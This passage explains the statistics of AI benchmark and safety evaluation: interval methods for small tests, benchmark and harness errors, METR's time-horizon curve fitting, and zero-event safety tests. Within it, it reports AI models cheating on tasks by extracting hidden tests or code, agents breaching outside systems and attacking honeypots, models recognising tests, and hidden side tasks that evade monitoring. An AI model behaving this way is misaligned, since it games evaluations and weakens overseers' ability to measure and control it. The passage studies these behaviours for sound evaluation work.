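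A tester can use the same reasoning to decide how many questions to write. If B's true lead is 4 points, a 500-question test will detect it 38% of the time with the unpaired method and 74% of the time with the paired one. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point lead 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. His example seems to contain a slip, since his assumed correlation of 0.5 gives about 730 questions, and 969 corresponds to a correlation of one-third. But his advice to use at least 1,000 questions is reasonable for ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. If two models disagree on 12% of the questions, as in the table, detecting a 3-point lead takes about 1,040.

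A leaderboard of 22 models contains 231 pairs to compare. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair with a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce about 12 "significant" differences. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends putting confidence intervals on the ranks as well, so a table might list a model as between second and sixth.

### Small tests

Many of the hardest benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 questions, since each question may take an expert days to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers should not use the ordinary interval with fewer than a few hundred questions. That interval assumes that the average score approximately follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption when there are many independent results, but the approximation can be poor with few questions.

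Researchers used a simulation to check how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation with the same assumptions gives about 77% for 10 questions and 50% for 3.

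Most of the shortfall at 10 questions comes from tests on which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. If a model gets 20 out of 20, s is 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed answers, has the same problem, because every resample of 20 right answers contains only right answers. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals of zero width in real results from a 15-question maths competition and a 20-question test of tool use, and other intervals that extended above 100%.

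They recommend two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, from 1927, which contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the score. That standard error is zero only for true rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so the interval always has some width. The other is a credible interval with a uniform prior, which treats every true rate as equally probable beforehand. This prior has the same effect on the average estimate as adding one right and one wrong answer to the data.

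| Result | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson interval | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |

The interval in the top row stops at 99.9%, even though the model made no mistakes, because a 95% credible interval of this kind leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. For a perfect score, it makes more sense to publish only a lower limit, which is 87% with a uniform prior. The choice of prior matters more in small tests. Another common prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, raises the lower end of the interval from 84% to 88%.

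The simulation favoured the uniform prior because the true rates were drawn from the distribution that the prior assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with other distributions and with fixed rates, and the credible interval generally did at least as well as the ordinary one. The ordinary interval's weakness also shows up without assuming any distribution. A model with a true rate of 95% has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20, and the ordinary interval then misses the true rate. The ordinary interval covers the true rate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for either replacement.

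Miller's advice still holds for large benchmarks. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the ordinary interval is 76.5% to 83.5% and the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%. The methods differ more again if the questions come in a few related groups. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated such tests, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published two results in 2026: 3 completed runs out of 10 in April, and 6 out of 10 in May. These samples are too small to establish that the true success rate doubled. If the true rate was 45% both times, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 26% of such comparisons. With uniform priors, the probability that the rate rose is 90%. Someone who knew that the later runs used a more capable model could reasonably assign a higher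 probability, but the increase would come from that knowledge, not from the 20 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, a tester would need about 40 runs each time.

### Which questions does the interval refer to?

Running a model on one task ten times, or many more, measures how well it does on that task but gives little information about how it would do on a similar one. The same distinction between tested and similar tasks applies to a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

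Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give the two quantities separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, part of NIST's guidance on AI evaluation. "Benchmark accuracy" is the model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Miller's evenly spread example shows how much their standard errors can differ on a 100-question benchmark.

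| Answers to each question | Standard error for these questions | Standard error for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |

A tester who runs the benchmark 100 times knows almost exactly how the model does on those questions, but the standard error for similar questions stays at 2.9 points or more unless the tester adds new questions. A developer could correctly publish either 0.4 or 2.9 as the standard error, and a reader given just the number wouldn't know whether it covered only the benchmark's questions or similar ones too. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions.

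The ordinary standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the chance variation in which questions the benchmark's developers chose. For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model together. On 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method usually produced narrower intervals than simpler methods. The extra precision depends on assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine, and testers can check some of these against the data.

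The method can also show where more testing would help. The AI models averaged about 83% on two groups of questions, one about tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question than on each logic question, but their success varied more between table questions. Adding new questions would therefore help a tester more with tables, while repeating the same questions would help more with logic.

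Comparing a model with people adds uncertainty because the people are also a sample. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) is a reasoning benchmark of 37 questions, with scores from human volunteers. Its developers' best estimate put GPT-5, a 2025 model, at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the choice of questions and people and the variation between runs, they were 95% confident only that it was at the 86th percentile or higher. The questions and the people contributed about equally to the uncertainty, and the runs contributed less.

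Benchmark authors write the questions they can, and often discard those that current models find easy, rather than drawing at random from a list of all possible questions. Colclough, the critic of the GUM in an earlier section, accepted treating a fixed error as random when a laboratory had really picked its instrument from a batch. By that standard, generalized accuracy is well justified for template-generated problems, but less so for 43 problems that mathematicians chose for their difficulty.

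Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how well the model will do their own work. Neither kind of accuracy is a good guide to that unless the work resembles the benchmark questions. A hospital's records may be messier than a medical exam, and its staff may phrase their requests less clearly. An interval calculated from the exam answers does not show how much these differences affect the model's accuracy, which can only be measured by testing the model on a sample of the hospital's own cases.

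### Errors larger than the interval

Every interval so far assumes that the tester ran the model in a suitable way and marked the answers correctly. A failure in either causes systematic error, which asking more questions doesn't reduce.

The harness used to test a model can affect its score more than random error does. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores from the same day on a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. For comparison, the usual 95% margin of error for a score of 62.7% on 100 right-or-wrong questions is about 9.5 points, a quarter of the gap between the two results.

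Both results are valid. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task. The foundation uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies, because the test conditions are the same for all of them. The higher score is more relevant to a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's software. But a reader who compares one company's 99.9% with another's Standard score is comparing software as well as models.

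Faulty questions can also distort a score more than chance does. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the official answer was wrong for half of those problems, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored about 79% on the original version.

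OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that Qiu used, and published the results in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the auditors examined 138 of the 500 tasks. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. The share of faulty tasks among the other 362 is probably lower, since the auditors chose the 138 because models often failed them. The ordinary margin of error for a score of 80% is 3.5 points, so the flawed tests could have lowered a good model's score by several times that margin.

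They also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, which would raise scores. The two biases act in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

Wrong official answers distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves, at least while models are well below the maximum. If 10% of the official answers are wrong and no model reproduces the mistakes, models that answer 80% and 90% of the questions correctly will score 72% and 81%, so the lead shrinks only from 10 points to 9. But once all the leading models can solve nearly every sound question, the remaining differences depend largely on the faulty ones, and a model that memorised a wrong official answer during training can outscore a model that worked out the correct one.

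A test repeated later may not measure the same thing. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for software-engineering research, warns that a company can update a commercial model, or the computers that run it, without changing the model's name. Two scores under one name can therefore differ because of chance, a change to the model, or both. Recording the test date and keeping the model's answers would at least let a later tester look for a change.

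### What do developers publish?

In the post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, surveys recent charts from AI companies and finds that many still show no uncertainty. He also cites a count of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% used any statistical test.

Arawjo found that where companies do draw error bars, nearly all extend one standard error, which corresponds to about 68% confidence, and most aren't clearly labelled. Scale AI, for example, printed averages with an unexplained "±" and called the figure a "range" on its leaderboard. The research group METR was the only one he came across that used labelled 95% intervals, in its chart of time horizons (the length of task a model can complete). Arawjo describes charts he happened to see, so his post gives examples of the problem but not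 a reliable measure of how common it is.

A label should say what kind of error bars a chart shows, as one of Arawjo's examples illustrates. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and Arawjo objects that this doesn't say whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. The wording also suggests that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem and kept the set of problems fixed. If so, the bars show only the uncertainty in the model's accuracy on those particular problems. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems, so they may be much too short for someone who wants to know how the model would do on similar ones.

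Arawjo wants companies to draw 95% intervals instead, because readers tend to treat bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. His advice improves charts of single scores, but it can mislead readers who compare models tested on the same questions. In the 500-question example, the 95% intervals run from 76.5% to 83.5% for A and from 80.8% to 87.2% for B. These intervals overlap, even though the paired comparison gives good evidence that B is better. Charting the difference, 4 ± 3.0 points, would avoid this problem.

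Published confidence intervals can be too narrow or too wide. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models was one of the first from a large developer to include confidence intervals for many benchmarks. Miller concluded that the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, because Meta didn't account for several questions sharing a passage. Others were too wide, because Meta used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on questions that allowed partial credit.

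Academic conferences have asked for more detail. Under an author checklist printed in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), researchers should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as the 105% in the table of small tests. However, authors fill in the checklist themselves and can answer that their paper includes no error bars.

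*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post, argues that the necessary statistical tools already exist but describes adoption of these methods as "uneven". When NIST asked for comments on a separate draft about running benchmarks, it similarly wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

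## How much of an AI capability estimate comes from the analyst's assumptions?

Anyone who has a model's answers can check its benchmark score. For some other measures of AI capability, the analyst fits a curve to the results and reads an estimate off it, so the estimate depends partly on the choice of curve.

The best-known example is METR's time horizon. It is the time a skilled human needs to do tasks that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon is about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) thinks METR's chart of time horizons has done a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress.

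### From test runs to a time horizon

These two values come from Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group measures these lengths by paying professionals to attempt each task and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. When a task has no reliable human times, METR generally relies on an expert's estimate.

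The AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it isn't a separate measurement.

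Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The table shows the curve with those values.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

METR computes a 95% interval by bootstrapping, the resampling method from the previous section. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR's software draws families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

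The upper limit is much further from 12 hours than the lower limit is. As Lee explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to tell where its ability ends, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. If a model solved every task, the curve would keep fitting better as h increased, so there would be no upper limit. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

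As with benchmark questions, running the same tasks more times would not help much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How a penalty on the slope acts as a prior

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software did not choose the h and β that made the results most probable. It chose the values that maximised

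C × L − β²

where L is the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed results) and C was 10. The second term penalises steep slopes. Programmers call this regularisation and often use it to prevent extreme fits.

The penalty is mathematically the same as a prior. Dividing the expression by C doesn't change which values maximise it, so the software was maximising

L − β²/C

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

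log posterior = L + log prior + constant

If the prior for the slope β is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, the logarithm of its density is −β²/(2s²) plus a constant. If the analyst also gives the curve's other parameter a flat prior, the two expressions match when 2s² = C. The software was therefore finding the peak of the posterior under a slope prior with standard deviation √(C/2), or about 2.2 when C is 10.

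Readers can't judge the prior's strength from C = 10 alone, because the strength also depends on the weights METR gives the tasks in the sum L. The prior looks weak for a slope of 0.6, but dividing all the weights by 100 would reduce its standard deviation to 0.22. Without the penalty, the same change wouldn't affect the fit.

The prior is also hard to defend. It peaks at a slope of zero, which would mean that AI models do equally well on tasks of any length. It assigns equal probability to a model doing better on longer tasks and to it doing worse.

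The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. This affected long horizons most because METR has few longer tasks. Suppose the results show that a strong model succeeds at 80% of 2-hour tasks, but there are hardly any longer tasks. Its 50% horizon is then 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. That is 8 hours with a slope of 1 and 9.3 hours with a slope of 0.9. For a weak model that succeeds at 20% of 2-minute tasks, the same change in slope reduces the horizon from 30 seconds to 26. If a model has plenty of tasks on both sides of its 50% point, the slope hardly affects the estimate.

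According to METR's note of 20 March, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so some old values were up to 25% too high. METR kept the penalty in its software but set C to 100,000, which makes the prior practically flat.

METR predicted results better when it pulled each model's slope towards the average for all models than when it used a flat prior. It tested various curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A stronger pull gave better predictions, and the best method gave every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, independently found that a shared slope did better than METR's method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

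A strong prior can therefore improve the estimate if it is centred on a sensible value. It also changes the result considerably. With the shared slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8.4 hours instead of 12.

### How far do the other choices move the result?

The March note covers several other choices METR could reasonably have made differently. The table shows how much each one changes recent models' horizons.

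| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Included in its interval |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually 5–10% either way, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Mostly lower |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
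| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Smaller effect |

The shape of the curve matters because AI models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A steep curve gives such failures almost no chance of happening, so when they do happen, the fitted curve becomes shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the results so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

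A few task results can change a capability estimate considerably. About 15% of METR's tasks are publicly available, so an AI model could have seen them during training. Excluding these tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those in RE-Bench. METR thinks the drop probably reflects the influence of a handful of tasks rather than cheating.

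The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, which raises the horizons of the best models. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the lengths, recording how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero error. The method is rough, since adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

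METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the result within the published interval, and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. The individual changes do keep the result within the interval, but several of them move the 50% horizon in the same direction. If METR leaves out the public tasks and also corrects for errors in task lengths, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the 5.3-to-66-hour interval. The published estimate of 12 hours is near the top of the range that METR's alternatives give.

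The choice of tasks can substantially change METR's estimates. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR also switched testing software, but found that this explained only a small part of the changes.

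The larger task suite narrowed the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the bootstrap treats all task lengths as exact.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts had a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%. If someone gives up after 6 hours, the task probably takes longer than 6 hours, but METR uses only the times of those who succeed. A METR author explains that this is because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Excluding failed attempts lowers the horizons, whereas most of the choices in the March note raise them.

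The rate of progress is less sensitive to these choices. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. If it overestimated only the long tasks, recent progress would look faster than it was.

### How should a tester score cheating?

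METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than with any public model it had previously tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

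| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, although no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so almost nothing constrained the curve at long task lengths.

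Each interval describes how much the horizon might vary with a different selection of tasks under the same scoring rule. The intervals can't include uncertainty about the rule, because METR did not pick it at random. The rules also measure different things. Scoring cheating as a failure measures how often the model solves tasks in the permitted way, which underestimates its ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Scoring it as a success measures how often the model gets the required output by any means. Discarding the attempts assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated are otherwise similar to the rest.

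A single interval from 5 to 11,400 hours would cover the first two rows, but readers would interpret its whole width as random error. It would also hide that someone who cares only about permitted solutions can ignore the second row. To combine the rows properly, METR would need the probability that the model could have solved each task without cheating, which the test results don't provide.

METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. In effect, METR relied on a prior and told readers what that prior was based on.

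### What a Bayesian reanalysis found

METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. An independent analyst refitted the data with a Bayesian version of item response theory, which, like the mixed models in the previous section, estimates task difficulty and model ability together. Tasks of the same length turned out to vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

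The analyst also tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability. One has a constant doubling time, two have doubling times that get shorter, and one levels off. All four fit the existing results about equally well but give very different forecasts. In the forecast that levels off, AI models almost never reach a one-month horizon. Anyone who forecasts a date therefore has to rely on a prior about which shape is right. The other priors came from AI coding tools. The analyst thought they looked reasonable and left the details in the published code.

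A METR researcher replied that some of the four shapes would fit poorly if the data went back to 2019. The analyst added the older results and found that all four still fit about equally well.

The reanalysis also considered two possible meanings of the 80% horizon. It could be the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds at 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter because success rates can't exceed 100%, so easy tasks don't make up for hard ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, the analyst got 21 minutes by the first definition and less than 1 minute by the second. METR's published estimate was about 15 minutes.

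A statistician who works with METR agreed that the second definition is right. But the statistician's own Bayesian analysis put recent models' 80% horizons at about twice METR's published values, while the reanalysis put them far below those values. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human completion times had been estimated, not measured. If an expert estimates 1 hour for a task that really takes 5, the task will seem unusually hard for AI models given its listed length. The reanalysis counts this as a difference in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon. The statistician handled those tasks separately and calculated the horizons only from tasks with measured human times. The choice of tasks therefore mattered at least as much as whether the method was Bayesian.

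### Software that asks for a prior

METR either fits a separate slope for every AI model or gives them all the same one. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis is a middle option in which each model has its own slope, but the analyst uses a prior in which the slopes cluster around a common average. The analyst then estimates from the data how closely they cluster.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a software package for Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations. It is designed for results in nested groups, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and for evaluations with very few results. The analyst specifies a prior for each unknown quantity, and the software calculates the posterior. Others can replace a prior and repeat the calculation.

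Suppose an AI model succeeds at 40% of hacking tasks on average across many groups of tasks, and then succeeds in all three attempts at a new group, for a raw success rate of 100%. A hierarchical analysis moves the estimate for that group towards 40%, by an amount that depends on how much the groups differ. The table expresses the prior as a number of earlier attempts with a 40% success rate.

| How much the groups differ | Prior is equivalent to | Estimate for the new group |
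|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 1 attempt | 85% |
| Moderately | 10 attempts | 54% |
| Very little | 40 attempts | 44% |

The data show which row is appropriate when there are dozens of groups, but three or four groups provide little information about how much groups differ, so the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's prior for that difference. Evaluations with few results may therefore need this kind of software most and also be the most sensitive to the prior.

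The other drawbacks are practical. The calculations take longer, and the analyst has to check that they worked and defend several priors instead of one formula. The METR author gives similar reasons for using the simple curve, even though a more flexible one would be better. METR wanted people to understand the method, had too few tasks to estimate many more quantities, and already needed about 300,000 curve fits to reproduce its results. The March note lists a fully Bayesian analysis as a possible improvement, but METR doubts that it would move the results outside the published intervals.

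### Is human time the right scale?

METR's curve also assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 AI models. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They did not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

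Other critics doubt that the results generalize well to ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges the first problem. Its software must be able to score every task automatically, and none of the tasks involves working with others. The METR author adds that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually.

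Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such estimates with data from inside AI companies. AI models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, but they were extrapolated from another capability index, not measured by METR. METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was about 4 hours, or 15 times the OpenAI figure.

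Part of this gap comes from who is being timed. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the 4 hours to 24 minutes, fairly close to 16. But the companies were probably using newer models than Mythos Preview, and those models should have had longer horizons, so the difference in human speed is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

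METR revised its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that need judgement. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Adding such tasks makes the suite more like real research, but it also makes the results depend more on human graders' opinions.

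Earlier that month, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had estimated that progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For its overall conclusion, METR gave a wider range, from 1.3 to 3. It warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and might overstate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier comparison period might have been unusually slow. The 95% interval does not account for either possibility.

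Readers can't easily replace METR's judgements with their own in this case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

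## What does it show when an AI safety test finds nothing?

Suppose a tester sends an AI model 100 dangerous requests and gets no harmful outputs. If the model's true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 2.95%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3%. A model that gave a harmful output for one request in 50 would produce none in 13% of such tests.

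For larger tests, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 is also the upper limit for a detector that records no counts.

| Number of trials | 95% upper limit if none is harmful | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand event |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

These figures assume unrelated requests. A hundred rewordings of one request give less information, just as several questions about one passage do.

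A report of zero events is hard to interpret without the number of trials. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes "honeypot" tests, which give a model a very hard hacking task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI built them after its agents had compromised another company's systems during an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and its successor Astra never did, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran. With 20 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on Astra's rate of attempts would be 14%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.3%.

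Even a few tests would be enough to show that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 56% rate would get through ten independent tests without an attempt about once in 3,700 tries. But ten tests would do little to show whether Astra's rate is 10% or one in a million.

### How the prior changes the limit

Unlike the 3% limit, a statement about the probable rate requires a prior. The table shows 95% credible upper limits after 100 trials with no harmful outputs.

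| Prior | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Every rate equally probable | 2.9% |
| More weight on rates near 0% and 100% | 1.9% |
| An average of 5%, with the weight of 100 earlier trials | 4.5% |

The last prior might suit a tester whose previous model gave harmful answers 5% of the time and who has no reason to think the new one is safer.

The prior matters much more when the question is whether the model ever produces the harmful output. Suppose a tester gives a 50% probability to "never". If the tester spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%, 100 trials with no harmful output raise the probability of "never" to 99%. If the tester instead puts the other 50% on a rate of one in a thousand, the same result raises it only to 52%. Most of the rates in the first calculation would have produced a harmful output within 100 trials, but a rate of one in a thousand usually would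 not.

### When the test misses part of the behaviour

These limits apply only to the model's behaviour in the test. If the test brings out a harmful behaviour half as often as real use would, the 3% limit becomes 6% for real use, and the tester needs about 6,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand real uses.

Weak prompts or tools can do more damage in a test of capability, because the losses multiply when a task has several steps. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of completing each of a task's four steps. It will finish the whole task 2.6% of the time, and 100 runs have a 93% chance of producing at least one success. If poor prompting halves the success rate at each step, the model will finish only 0.16% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 100 runs drops to 15%.

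A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention this. Claude Opus 4.6 was less likely than its predecessor to mention being tested, but Anthropic did not take this as proof that it recognised fewer tests.

More trials don't solve this problem, just as more data can't rule out an unnoticed fault in a physics experiment. If a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model recognises the tests and behaves well only for that reason, 3,000 clean trials can't reduce that chance.

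Monitoring a model during real use helps, but it can also miss things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no cases of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or long-term strategic deception. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. If so, finding nothing is less reassuring than it would have been for an earlier model.

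### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Companies test models on hundreds or thousands of requests, but deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If a model responded harmfully to one in a thousand dangerous requests, a billion such requests would produce a million harmful outputs.

Jones and colleagues' method gets more information from each request. Because a model picks its words partly at random, one that refuses a request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying with the same request. They call this chance the elicitation probability. Researchers who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate its chance of giving one particular harmful answer before that answer ever appears. Without those probabilities, they have to repeat the request many times to estimate the chance.

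Jones and colleagues next convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst request in a much larger set.

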